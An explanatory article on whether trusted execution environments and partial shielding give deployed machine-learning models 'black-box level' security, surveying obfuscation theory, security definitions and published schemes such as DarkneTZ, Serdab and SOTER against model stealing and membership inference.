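# Black-box level security for deployed AI models, and whether partial hardware shielding provides it

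## Protecting a model on hardware its owner does not control

A machine-learning model is, in practice, a large file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can run the model, copy it and sell the copy. A company can keep the file to itself by running the model on its own servers and answering requests over the internet. If it ships the model to a customer's phone, laptop or data centre, it needs another way to keep the numbers secret. Researchers have worked for several years on hardware protection, particularly a lower-overhead form that protects only part of the model. They usually aim for "black-box level" security, which means that the person holding the device should learn no more about the model than someone who can only send it inputs and read its answers.

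Companies ship models to users' devices because remote servers have drawbacks. VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues (2019) note in *Confidential Deep Learning* that each request may send a large amount of data over the network, and that users without a connection get no service. Running the model locally also keeps the user's data on the device. Apple now puts two language models on its customers' devices, one with 3 billion parameters (the numbers stored in the model file) and one with 20 billion, according to iThome's *蘋果借力Google開發第三代基礎AI模型* (June 2026). The larger one is stored in flash memory. Simon (2026) reports in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that macOS 27 put it on every Mac that can run Apple Intelligence. He studied it only from the outside, by monitoring disk reads and power draw, because Apple's licence forbids decompiling and reverse engineering.

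In data centres the motive is often regulation. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announces that Anthropic's Claude models can now run inside customers' own buildings, for public bodies and regulated firms that must keep certain data on site. The range includes Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*. The customer provides space and power, while Amazon's cloud division installs and operates the machines, so the customer has less control over them than a phone's owner has over a phone. Other customers insist on infrastructure that they run themselves. There, writes Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the model's builder has no technical means of enforcing a contract once the model has left the building. (Her article covers a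 product launch by OPAQUE, a company that sells a remedy.)

### An app that names skin conditions

Suppose a firm wants a phone app that identifies a skin condition from a photograph. It downloads a public image classifier trained on a huge collection of everyday pictures, and trains it further on private photographs from a group of clinics. It then ships the resulting model inside the app, so anyone who installs the app is a potential attacker.

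The classifier is a neural network, which consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list, and the first list is the pixels of the photograph. A single unit in a layer multiplies every incoming number *a* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*:

*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

A layer's weights form a matrix, so computing the layer amounts to a matrix multiplication. *Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy network to read handwritten digits. The network takes in 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and has 64 units in its first layer, so that layer alone has 784 × 64 = 50,176 weights. Ordinary image classifiers have millions of weights, and some have more than a hundred million.

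Layers of this kind are linear, as are convolution layers, which slide one small set of weights across the image. Multiplying matrices together only gives another matrix, so a stack of linear layers would be no more capable than a single one. Designers therefore put non-linear layers in between. The most common, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and has no weights. The linear layers hold nearly all the weights and do nearly all the computation. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of about 1.5% for the non-linear layers' share of the computation.

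Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known labels. Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a finished model, called the base model, so it needs far fewer examples than training from scratch. Ordinary fine-tuning on the clinic photographs changes weights throughout the network, and traces of the photographs may be anywhere in it. The base model stays public, so the attacker can download it, and may well be able to work out which one the firm used. The firm wants to keep the fine-tuned model, called the protected model, secret.

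How much of it the attacker gets depends on the kind of access:

- With **white-box access**, the attacker can read the weights and every intermediate value. An app that stores its model as an ordinary file gives this to any determined user, who controls the phone's operating system, memory and storage.
- With **query-only access**, also called black-box access, the attacker can submit photographs and read whatever the app returns. That may include confidence scores, such as 0.81 for eczema and 0.12 for psoriasis.
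- **Label-only access** is query-only access without the scores. The attacker sees the word "eczema" and nothing else.

Label-only access is a realistic target for phone apps. Zhang and colleagues took eight common on-device tasks, collected the three most downloaded Android apps for each, and found that all 24 returned only a label. But returning only a label gives little protection by itself, because if the user can read the memory the model runs in, they can read the scores there too.

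### What an attacker wants from the model

The first thing an attacker may want is the model itself. In model stealing, the attacker builds a surrogate model that performs like the protected one. This is trivial with white-box access, because copying the model file gives a perfect surrogate. With query-only access, the attacker has to gather photographs, run each through the app, record the answers and train a new network on the resulting pairs. The query budget is the number of answers the attacker may collect. Zhang and colleagues describe white-box stealing as accurate and needing almost no queries, and query-only stealing as inaccurate and usually needing tens of thousands. A successful attacker can use the surrogate to offer a rival skin app without having paid for clinic photographs, or to search privately for pictures that fool the original.

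In membership inference, the attacker already has a particular photograph, say of an acquaintance's arm, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If it was, the acquaintance had been a patient at one of the clinics. Networks tend to give higher confidence scores to pictures they were trained on than to new ones, and the attack exploits this difference. The attacker collects scores for pictures known to be in or out of the training data, trains a small second classifier to tell the two groups apart by their scores, and applies it to the photograph. The result is still a guess. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, so only accuracy above 50% counts as leakage. An attacker with label-only access has no scores, but can first steal a surrogate model and use its scores instead, hoping that they show the same pattern.

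Neither attack requires white-box access, so hiding the weights cannot rule out either of them. Zhang and colleagues say that they do not try to stop leakage through the labels. A black-box level guarantee requires that the deployed model leak no more than query-only access to it would, so an app could fully satisfy the guarantee even if its answers alone give away a great deal. Formal versions differ over what counts as "no more".

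### What a trusted execution environment isolates

Cryptographic methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but Zhang and colleagues reject them because they require too much computation for phones and small devices. The usual alternative is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor designed so that the device's owner and operating system cannot read its code and data. Intel's version for desktops and servers is SGX. Most phones have Arm's TrustZone. As VanNostrand and colleagues describe it, TrustZone divides one processor into a "Normal world", where the phone's operating system and apps run, and a "Secure world" with memory that the Normal world cannot reach. Even a user who has taken control of the operating system therefore cannot read that memory.

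The skin app could store its weights on the phone in encrypted form. When the user takes a photograph, a small trusted program in the Secure world fetches the encrypted weights through shared memory. It decrypts them and runs the network inside the Secure world, then returns a label such as "eczema". The user can see the encrypted file, the photograph and the label, but not the decrypted weights. TEEs also provide remote attestation, a cryptographic check that lets the firm confirm remotely which program is running inside the TEE before trusting it.

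Running the whole model this way is full shielding, and it leaves the attacker with label-only access if the TEE works as intended. Much of this research relies on the assumption that it does. VanNostrand and colleagues leave hardware and timing attacks out of their analysis, and Zhang and colleagues treat everything inside the TEE as secure while acknowledging that attacks on TEEs exist.

### Why full shielding looked too slow

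Memory was the first obstacle. In 2019, trusted programs under OP-TEE, an open-source system for TrustZone, had about 7 MB of secure memory, according to VanNostrand and colleagues. MobileNet-v2, an image classifier designed for phones, needed 630 MB to run. A program can work within the limit by loading one layer at a time and discarding it before loading the next, but this swapping is slow.

Liu and colleagues measured how much a trusted execution environment (TEE) slowed training on a Raspberry Pi 3B, a cheap single-board computer. They trained their digit-reading network for ten passes over the data. This took 352 to 366 seconds outside the TEE, depending on the batch size, and 400 to 405 seconds inside it with all three layers loaded at once, an increase of 11 to 13%. When they swapped layers in and out, training took between 5,972 and 12,629 seconds. The worst case was about 31 times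 slower than the unswapped run, partly because of needless swaps that the researchers found in their code. Loading strictly one layer at a time was 15 to 22 times slower. The TEE itself therefore added little time for a network small enough to fit, and most of the slowdown came from swapping, though people often conflate the two. Running a finished model should slow down less, because training has to write every altered layer back to storage and writing was the slowest step.

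The second obstacle is that the TEE is on the main processor, while neural networks run fastest on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of multiplications at once. To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues ran three well-known image classifiers on a desktop, first entirely inside SGX on an Intel Core i7-8700 processor (2017) and then entirely on an unprotected Nvidia GTX 1080 graphics card (2016).

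| Classifier | Images per second, all in SGX | Images per second, all on the GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.56 | 495.27 | 75 |
| ResNet18 | 7.67 | 288.56 | 38 |
| VGG16 | 1.55 | 103.10 | 67 |

They treat 30 images per second as the minimum speed for real-time use. At its fastest, full shielding reached only a quarter of that speed, while the bare GPU easily exceeded it.

Researchers often put this slowdown at "up to 50 times". Zhang and colleagues repeat that figure from *Slalom* (2018), an early system that divided a network between a TEE and a GPU, and elsewhere they cite the same source for a slowdown of about 30 times. Their own measurements range from 38 to 75 times. All these figures depend heavily on the machine and the network, and those in the table combine the slowdown from using SGX with the slowdown from giving up the graphics card. How much the slowdown matters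 also depends on the app. At 7.67 images a second, ResNet18 takes about 130 milliseconds per photograph, which a user waiting for a diagnosis after tapping a button would hardly notice, but which would be too long for an app that labels live video.

Newer processors have relaxed the memory limit. Zhang and colleagues mention Intel's TDX, which can encrypt up to a terabyte, though they expect computation there to remain much slower than on GPUs. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) tested whole models of various sizes inside Arm's successor to TrustZone and concluded that full shielding there can be viable, though several obstacles to wide deployment remain. Memory is still short on other devices. In the tests for *Amulet* (2025), a more recent protection scheme, a Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models)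 had to be left out of the full-shielding comparison because it needed more memory than the device's TEE had. Models have also grown, and Apple's 20-billion-parameter model would fill 10 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. Some recent graphics processors have their own TEEs, which matters more for data centres than for phones.

### The compromise

Partial shielding keeps some of the model inside the TEE and runs the rest on the ordinary GPU. The firm might shield only the last few layers of its skin classifier, or only the non-linear ones. The GPU then does most of the multiplication at full speed, and the TEE handles a portion small enough to fit. However, the user can read the weights offloaded to the GPU. Some designs disguise these weights with weight obfuscation, a secret transformation whose effect on the results the TEE can undo with little computation.

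According to Zhang and colleagues, designers of such schemes have generally assumed that the exposed part reveals little more than a black-box interface would. One way to test this is to run the same attack with and without the offloaded weights, allowing the same queries each time, and divide the surrogate's accuracy in the first run by its accuracy in the second. If the surrogate reaches 60% accuracy with the weights and 20% without them, this relative accuracy is 3. A defence that provided black-box level security against that attack would score close to 1. For the skin app, the attacker in the first run would have most of the fine-tuned network, the public base model it came from, and as many labels as the query budget allows. Partial shielding provides black-box level security only if the exposed part of the fine-tuned network gives the attacker nothing useful beyond the base model and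 the labels.

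## Definitions of leaking no more than queries do

A promise that a device leaks "no more than query-only access" can mean three things, each with its own definition in the research literature. The strictest is that an attacker can compute nothing from the device that they could not compute from queries alone. A weaker one is that a rival will not manage to build an equally good skin classifier. The weakest is that the attacks tried so far have gained little from having the device. A defence can meet the weakest definition and still fail the strictest badly.

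### Simulation

The strictest definition comes from research on program obfuscation, the attempt to rewrite a program so that it still works but nobody can usefully read it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first published in 2001, call the ideal a "virtual black box". Anything an attacker can efficiently compute from the rewritten program, an efficient algorithm could also compute by sending inputs to the original and reading its outputs. This second algorithm is the simulator. In symbols:

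| Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*ᴾ(1^|*P*|) = 1] | ≤ *ε*(|*P*|)

*P* is the original program and *O*(*P*) is its obfuscated version. The attacker's algorithm *A* takes *O*(*P*) as input and outputs 0 or 1. The simulator *S* receives only the program's size, |*P*|, and can query *P* without seeing its code. The function *ε* is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the program grows. For every efficient *A*, there must be an efficient *S* for which the inequality holds for every program.

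With the skin app, an output of 1 might mean "my neighbour's photograph was in the training data" or "the third weight in layer nine is positive". If the exposed part of the model helps the attacker answer either question noticeably better than queries would, the app fails. An app can therefore fail by leaking something useless, but a proof under this definition also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

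Barak and colleagues restrict the attacker to a one-bit output because they want to prove a negative result, which is stronger if it rules out even the weakest version of the goal. That version is too weak for model stealing, since someone who holds an obfuscated classifier as ordinary software already has a perfect surrogate and can copy and sell it without understanding its code. A stronger definition requires the simulator to imitate the attacker's entire output so well that no efficient test can distinguish the two. Software alone cannot meet this definition because the attacker can simply output *O*(*P*), while the simulator would have to reconstruct an equivalent program from queries, which is infeasible for some functions.

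### Why software alone cannot provide it

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator meets even the one-bit definition for all programs. Their proof starts with two small programs that share two secret random *k*-bit strings, *a* and *b*.

- Program *C* returns *b* if its input is *a*. For every other input it returns *k* zeros.
- Program *D* takes another program as its input, runs that program on *a*, and returns 1 if the result is *b*. Otherwise it returns 0.

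An attacker who has obfuscated copies of *C* and *D* can run *D* on *C*. The output is always 1, however strong the obfuscation, because an obfuscated program must compute the same function as the original.

Now replace *C* with a program *Z* that returns zeros for every input. Running *D* on *Z* gives 1 only if *b* is all zeros, which has a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ, so the attacker can tell the two situations apart almost perfectly. The simulator could detect a difference only if it happened to submit *a*, or a program that returns *b* when given *a*. With 128-bit secrets there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values of *a*, so a billion billion guesses would have roughly a 3 in 10²¹ chance of success. The simulator must therefore output 1 about equally often in both situations, so no simulator can match the attacker, which always outputs 1 in the first and almost never does in the second.

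To turn this into a result about a single program, Barak and colleagues combine *C* and *D* and add an input bit that selects which one runs. The attacker separates the two and feeds *C* to *D*. If the programs take inputs of fixed length, the obfuscated *C* may be too long for *D* to accept. Barak and colleagues therefore use standard cryptographic tools to build a more elaborate *D* that lets the attacker test a *C* of any length.

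In the final construction, an attacker can reconstruct the original source code completely from any program that computes the same function, but someone limited to queries cannot predict even one chosen bit of information about that code better than by guessing. Giving the obfuscator unlimited computing time or allowing it occasional errors does not help. Under common assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard, the result extends to threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers. The gates in these circuits switch on when enough of their inputs are on, much like simple neural-network units, so restricting the question to neural networks would not by itself avoid the problem.

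The theorem rules out a general method that a firm could apply to any model and trust without further proof, but it does not show that a skin classifier is impossible to obfuscate. Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as "somewhat contrived", and nobody trains a classifier to recognise a secret password and inspect other programs.

### What trusted hardware changes

The attack on *C* and *D* works because the attacker has *C* in a form that another program can run. Hardware can prevent this if both programs are stored encrypted and the key exists only inside a protected processor. If the attacker submits the encrypted *C* as an input to *D*, *D* receives a meaningless string and returns 0. The attacker also can't sell a working copy, because the encrypted file is useless without the processor.

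In *HOP*, Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) designed a processor on this principle and proved that it meets a simulation definition. The definition uses an imaginary trusted party who accepts a program from the sender, runs it on any inputs the receiver chooses, and returns only the outputs. The processor meets the definition if no efficient observer can tell it apart from a simulator that interacts only with this trusted party.

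Encrypting the program was only a small part of the work, because a program's running time and memory accesses also reveal information about it. A program may finish sooner on some inputs than on others, so HOP runs every program for a fixed time that the sender chooses in advance. To hide the order in which a program reads memory, HOP uses oblivious RAM, which replaces each memory access with a series of accesses whose pattern does not depend on the program. HOP also makes these accesses on a fixed schedule and inserts dummy instructions when the program has none to run. A basic design of this kind would have been about 10,000 times slower than an unprotected processor. Nayak and colleagues reduced the slowdown to between 8 and 76 times on their test programs, which is in the same range as the slowdowns that led researchers to partial shielding.

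The proof by Nayak and colleagues also covers an attacker who rewinds the processor by restoring an old encrypted state and continuing with different data. HOP makes every run with the same program and input identical, so replaying a run only produces the old answers. They do not defend against attackers who measure power consumption or heat, or who induce hardware faults. They note that commercial hardware such as Intel's SGX does not hide memory access patterns, so moving a whole model into such a TEE does not reproduce their result.

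Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017) define a different model, closer to commercial TEEs, in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*. The device's owner can install a program in the protected area and send it inputs, and the processor returns each output with a signature for remote attestation. The program also remembers earlier inputs, which allows a kind of protection they call stateful obfuscation. In their example, a hospital places a sensitive database on someone else's server and allows analysts a limited number of statistical queries, after which the program stops answering.

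Pass and colleagues prove that neither perfect software obfuscation nor hardware without memory could enforce such a limit. In the skin app, for example, if the firm allows each user 500 photographs, a user who can reset the protected program to its original state gets another 500. A query budget is a technical guarantee only if the hardware keeps a count that the attacker cannot reset; otherwise it is a guess about how many queries the attacker will bother to make.

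These theorems apply to idealised hardware. Pass and colleagues do not claim that any existing processor provably matches their model, and they say the results hold only against attackers with the capabilities a given processor is supposed to withstand. They also study a "transparent enclave", which leaks everything inside the protected area except its signing key. Such hardware could still prove that the skin app had run the correct program, but the user could read all the model's weights.

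### Winning a stealing game

Cryptographers often define security through a game with a stated winning condition, and Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) do this for model stealing in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. They study language models whose offloaded weights are disguised. The attacker knows the architecture, the public base model and how the protection scheme works, but not the secret keys. For each offloaded layer, the attacker records the numbers sent to the GPU, the disguised weights and the product the GPU computes. The scheme may change its keys from time to time, and the attacker can collect up to *T* differently disguised versions of the model and up to *B* labelled examples.

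The attacker may use any efficient method, and finally outputs a surrogate. The attack succeeds if

accuracy of surrogate ≥ accuracy of protected model − *δ*

Zhou and colleagues set *δ* at 0.05 for their classification tasks. If the protected skin classifier is right 90% of the time, a surrogate must be right at least 85% of the time to count as a win.

This condition matches the firm's commercial concern better than a question about one bit does. On its own, though, it does not guarantee black-box level security, because it does not compare the attack with query-only access. If the task is easy and the public base model reaches 86% accuracy after training on a handful of labels, the attacker wins without looking at any offloaded weights, and no hardware could prevent it. Conversely, if queries alone give a surrogate with 40% accuracy and the offloaded weights raise this to 84%, the attacker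 still loses the game, although the device has leaked a great deal. The game also does not cover membership inference, so a defence could keep every surrogate below the threshold and still reveal whose photographs the clinics supplied.

Comparing how often attackers win with and without the offloaded material would fix the first two faults. The stronger simulation definition guarantees that the material gives attackers no advantage in this comparison, because the simulator could use queries to produce a surrogate just as good as the attacker's. Without a proof that a scheme meets that definition, the requirement to cover "any efficient method" is hard to satisfy, since an experiment can only try particular methods. Zhou and colleagues note that their criterion defines a successful attack but does not itself establish that any scheme prevents one.

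### Measured parity

Experiments can support a more modest claim, that known attacks do hardly any better with the device than with query-only access. Zhang and colleagues express it as

| *Security*(*C*) − *Security*(black-box) | < *Δ*

*C* is now a configuration of the defence, for example "shield the last three layers". Despite its name, *Security* measures risk, such as the accuracy of the stolen surrogate or of a membership guess, so lower is better. The black-box value comes from attacking a fully shielded model that returns only labels. Zhang and colleagues use the inequality to look for the configuration with the lowest overhead that is safe enough, repeating the search for three measures of model stealing and four of membership inference.

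The firm has to choose *Δ*, and the same difference in accuracy can correspond to different relative accuracies. Rises from 10% to 15% and from 50% to 55% are both differences of five percentage points, but the relative accuracies are 1.5 and 1.1. Reporting only one of the two measures can make the same leak look serious or trivial.

Measured parity depends on which attacks the experimenters ran. For example, suppose two weights deep inside the skin classifier are 0.8 and 0.4 in the public base model, so the first is twice the second. Fine-tuning on the clinic photographs changes them to 0.9 and 0.3, so the first is now three times the second. Before offloading the layer, the firm multiplies all the layer's weights by a secret number, 7, so the GPU receives 6.3 and 2.1.

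An experimenter tests this defence with an attack that copies the offloaded numbers, which are far too large, into a surrogate and then trains it on labels from the app. If the surrogate reaches 40% accuracy, the same as one built from the base model and the labels alone, the measured difference is zero and the defence passes for any *Δ*.

A second attacker divides 6.3 by 2.1, gets 3, and knows that fine-tuning raised the ratio. Suppose the labels are equally compatible with a model in which fine-tuning lowered it. A simulator that has only the labels must then output "raised" with the same probability for both models, so for at least one of them its output differs from the attacker's at least half the time, and the defence fails the simulation test. This failure would also matter in practice, because if the layer has 50,000 weights, the attacker now knows all of them except for one common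 factor and could try different factors until the surrogate works.

Parity can also mislead in the other direction if the query-only attack is poor. An attack on the device may beat it only because it uses the labels better, in which case the difference is not evidence about the offloaded weights. Running the same attack with and without those weights, as Zhang and colleagues do, reduces this risk.

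### Models that queries give away

A model can have a proof of simulation security and still be unprotected. Barak and colleagues observe that any class of programs that can be learned exactly from queries is trivial to obfuscate. The obfuscator can publish the learning algorithm's output, which gives an attacker nothing they could not have obtained from queries.

Suppose, for example, that a firm sold the first layer of the digit-reading network, with its 784 inputs and 64 units, as a complete product and returned all 64 outputs exactly. For a blank image, with every input at zero, each unit outputs its constant *b*. For an image in which only the first pixel is 1, each unit outputs *w*₁ + *b*, and subtracting *b* leaves *w*₁. Repeating this for every pixel gives all 50,176 weights in 785 queries, including the blank image.

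The firm could therefore publish the weights and still satisfy the simulation definition, because the simulator would make its 785 queries, work out the weights, run the attacker's algorithm on them and output the same result.

Real classifiers are harder to learn. They have non-linear layers, and an app that returns only "eczema" reveals far less per query than one that returns 64 exact numbers, so how much an attacker can extract has to be measured. The example also depends on the query budget. The original definition lets the simulator make any number of queries that grows polynomially with the program's size. If the product stopped answering after 500 queries, a fair comparison would limit the simulator to 500 too, and printing the weights would then break the guarantee.

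### What a claim has to specify

Since the comparison is always with some particular form of query-only access, two firms can promise black-box level security and mean quite different things. To be testable, a claim has to settle at least these points:

- The output interface. Zhang and colleagues compare with an app that returns only labels, so exposing the confidence scores would break the guarantee even if every weight stayed hidden.
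- The query budget, and whether the TEE enforces it. Zhang and colleagues allow fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples. For a classifier trained on 50,000 photographs, that means fewer than 500.
- What the attacker already knows. The designers of *MirageNet* (2026), a partial-shielding scheme, assume that attackers have all public model data and know how the protection works. The query-only attacker in the comparison needs the same knowledge. Otherwise the experiment would count the public base model as a leak from the device.
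- Everything that crosses the TEE boundary, and how often the attacker sees it. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes a common pattern in which the TEE adds a random mask to some data, sends the result to the GPU, and removes the mask's effect afterwards. A mask *M* that the TEE uses once can hide its data *X*₁ completely. If the TEE uses it again for *X*₂, the attacker subtracts one message from the other and obtains *X*₁ − *X*₂.
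- Whether the attacker only watches. Zhou and colleagues assume a device owner who records everything but runs the protocol correctly. A real owner could also make the GPU return false results and study how the label changes, and a proof against passive attackers does not cover this.
- What the hardware withstands. The *MirageNet* designers assume a perfectly secure TEE, while Zhou and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical or timing effects.

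"Negligible" describes how an attacker's advantage shrinks as program size grows without limit, but a product such as a skin classifier has a fixed size. A usable guarantee for that product would state numbers, for instance that an attacker with a given amount of computing power and 500 queries gains an advantage of at most one in a million.

### Applying the simulation test to partial shielding

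In partial shielding, the attacker sees the offloaded weights and all data passing between the TEE and the GPU. A scheme meets the stronger simulation definition only if a simulator with the public base model and the permitted queries can convincingly imitate everything the attacker sees.

Weights copied unchanged from the base model pass the test easily because the simulator can download them, which is why Zhang and colleagues recommend offloading only weights that have never been trained on private data. Fine-tuned weights in plain form fail. To imitate them, the simulator would have to work out from labels how the clinic photographs changed each weight, which amounts to stealing that part of the model by queries alone. Shielding more layers reduces how much the attacker can read, but the deployment still fails the test if even one privately trained layer remains outside and queries do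 not reveal it. Hiding which weights are disguised does not help either. *MirageNet* describes partial obfuscation schemes that leave many weights unprotected and rely on attackers not knowing which ones. If those weights came from private training, the device has already exposed them, even if no attacker identifies them.

Disguised weights can pass if the disguise removes every trace of the originals. The simplest method adds a matrix *R* of random numbers to the weight matrix *W*. The GPU receives *W* + *R* and multiplies it by the layer's input *X*, and the TEE subtracts *XR* to recover *XW*. If *R* is uniformly random over a fixed range in which the arithmetic wraps around, *W* + *R* is also uniformly random, whatever *W* is, and the simulator can imitate it by drawing random numbers. But Zhou and colleagues point out that computing *XR* inside the TEE takes as much work as computing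 *XW* there, so using the GPU doesn't reduce the TEE's work. For the digit-reading layer, both need 50,176 multiplications per image.

Practical schemes therefore use disguises with enough structure that undoing them takes little computation, such as reordering the columns of *W* or changing only a few entries. A proof must then show that this structure leaks nothing useful, and Zhou and colleagues broke several published schemes by exploiting what it did leak. *Amulet* claims an information-theoretic proof that its obfuscated weights reveal nothing about the originals. Such a proof would hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but only for the observations it covers.

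A definition must also cover the numbers passed between layers, because they depend on the weights. Suppose a scheme hid *W* perfectly but sent the GPU the unmasked input to one layer and, after the TEE had applied ReLU, the unmasked input to the next. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so each photograph that makes a unit's value positive would give the attacker one linear equation in that unit's weights and constant. A unit with 784 inputs has 784 unknown weights and one unknown constant, so 785 suitable photographs would be enough to solve for all of them without attacking the method that hides *W*.

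## The designers' own tests of partial shielding

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 systems, published between 2018 and 2023, that split a neural network between a TEE and faster hardware. They set five aside, mostly because those systems do not try to stop anyone copying the model. They sorted the other ten into five types, according to whether the TEE holds the last layers, the first layers, the largest weights, a random selection of layers, or the non-linear layers, and picked one design to represent each type. The designers of the five chosen systems had evidence that their systems worked, but they had collected it for different goals, and only some were aiming for black-box level security.

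### Choosing which part to hide

The simplest way to split a network is to cut it between two layers. In *DarkneTZ*, Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) put the last layers in TrustZone and ran the earlier ones in the Normal world. They reasoned that the first layers of an image classifier learn general features, such as colours, while the last layers learn features specific to the task. In the skin app, an early layer might respond to edges and a late one to patterns typical of psoriasis. Earlier research had also found that the output layer reveals the most about which records were in the training data.

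Mo and colleagues tested the design against membership inference by a well-informed attacker. The attacker submitted a picture, recorded the output of every visible layer, and computed gradients, which show how each weight would change if the network trained on that picture. A second network then used these outputs and gradients to guess whether the picture was in the training data. To train this second network, the attacker already had half the data. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, that meant 25,000 of the 50,000 training pictures and 5,000 of the 10,000 test pictures. The researchers measured the attack's precision, which is the share of pictures it labelled as members that really were members. Random guessing would give a precision of 50%.

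| Training data | Network | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Attack precision, nothing shielded | Attack precision, last layer shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 97.0% | 43.9% | 84.7% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-7 | 83.8% | 62.7% | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 99.6% | 72.4% | 88.3% | 50.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | AlexNet | 40.3% | 31.5% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
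| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-7 | 57.1% | 48.6% | 54.2% | 50.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet | 62.1% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 50.2% |

Shielding the first layers instead made little difference to the attack. The CIFAR-100 results are more informative than the Tiny ImageNet results because the CIFAR-100 networks did far better on their training pictures than on new ones, and so had a lot to leak. The Tiny ImageNet networks leaked little even without protection. Every attack used only what remained visible. An attacker with 25,000 labelled training pictures could also have trained a replacement for the missing layer, but Mo and colleagues did not test this.

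Shielding the last layer added about 3% to the processor time for classifying a picture. Shielding as many layers as the TEE could hold made a single classification take up to ten times as long, mainly because the board had to start the trusted program first. Later classifications in the same session avoided that delay. The prototype ran entirely on the main processor, so the tests did not show how much a GPU would help. Mo and colleagues describe their aim as "model privacy", but their results support a claim only about membership inference. They never tried to steal a model, and their recommended setting leaves every layer except the last readable.

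*Serdab* (Elgamal and Nahrstedt, 2020) shields the first layers to protect users who send video to a cloud company for analysis, such as homeowners with security cameras. It treats the company that runs the machines as the attacker. The outputs of early layers still look like the original picture, so Serdab computes these layers inside SGX and passes the data to a GPU once nobody can recognise the picture. Applied to the skin app, this design would hide a patient's photograph from the server's operator, whereas the firm wants to hide its model from the patient.

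To find that point, they showed ten people 25 images made from the outputs of various layers in five networks. The participants could enlarge the images and had to name the object, which was one of ten kinds, such as a cat or a bus. They were always right when the image was larger than 110 × 110 pixels. Accuracy was slightly lower at 26 to 32 pixels across and dropped sharply at 12 to 18, so Elgamal and Nahrstedt set the limit at 20 × 20. They did not run a program that tries to reconstruct the picture. They argue that such a program would need either the hidden layers' weights or many pictures paired with their outputs, and that the cloud company would have neither. However, the five networks in their experiments were publicly available, so anyone who recognised one could have downloaded its early weights.

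One TEE and one GPU together processed 10,800 video frames 1.15 to 3.1 times as fast as a TEE alone. The gain was smallest for networks such as GoogLeNet, in which the picture remains recognisable until about 80% of the computation is done. Adding a second TEE on another machine raised the speed-up to between 3.2 and 4.7 times. *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) classifies Serdab as a system that protects users' data but does not keep the model confidential. Stealing a model from the layers that Serdab exposes would show that the split is unsuitable for the skin app, but it would not refute anything Elgamal and Nahrstedt claimed.

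The 2022 design that Zhang and colleagues call Magnitude splits the weights within each layer. The TEE holds the 1% with the largest absolute values, along with the ReLU layers, and the GPU holds the other 99% in plain form. For the digit-reading layer with 50,176 weights, about 500 would stay in the TEE. The split works because each unit computes a sum. Suppose a unit has weights 2.0, 0.1 and −0.2, and all three inputs are 1. The GPU computes −0.1 from the two small weights, and the TEE adds 2.0 to get the correct total of 1.9. An attacker who copies only the exposed weights gets −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero.

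A copy can therefore be 99% complete and still work badly, which is the main reason to expect the design to suffice. Its designers based their security claim on experiments, as did the designers of the other systems that expose plain weights. A weight's size shows how strongly it affects the output, but it is a poor guide to how much the weight reveals about private training. If the 2.0 weight came unchanged from the public base model, hiding it keeps nothing secret, while training on the clinic photographs may have changed the exposed 0.1 weight.

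### Disguising the exposed weights

Shen and colleagues wanted to offload most of the network without revealing its weights. Their system, SOTER, runs in SGX and keeps the network's first two operations there. It sends each later operation to the GPU with a probability of 80%, provided that scaling up the operation's weights or inputs scales up its result proportionally. All linear layers meet this condition, and so does ReLU if the multiplier is positive. Before offloading a layer, the TEE multiplies all the layer's weights by a secret random number, and it later divides the result by the same number.

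The disguise would be easy to undo if SOTER applied it only to the offloaded layers. Suppose a layer's true output is 3 and its secret number is 7, so the GPU computes 21. If the TEE restored the 3, applied ReLU and sent 3 back to the GPU, the attacker could divide 21 by 3 and learn the secret. SOTER therefore multiplies the TEE's outputs by secret numbers too. If the second secret number is 5, the attacker sees 21 and 15 and learns that the ratio of the secrets is 1.4, but learns neither secret. The TEE also replaces its secret numbers after a fixed number of uses, which depends on the size of the layer's matrix.

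SOTER also defends against an owner who makes the GPU return false results. The TEE stores ten random inputs for each offloaded layer, along with the correct outputs. Because the layer is linear, a weighted sum of these inputs must produce the same weighted sum of the outputs, so the TEE can create new test inputs and their correct outputs with little computation. It sends one test input with each batch of real data. Shen and colleagues altered the offloaded weights at random 10,000 times, and SOTER detected every change, using fewer than ten test inputs in 99.9% of cases.

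The designers claim "semantic security" for the weights, meaning that no attacker with realistic computing power can derive significant information about the original weights from the data the GPU receives. But they argue only that an attacker can't find the secret multipliers. Multiplying a whole layer by one number preserves the ratios between its weights, and the second attacker on the skin app used those ratios.

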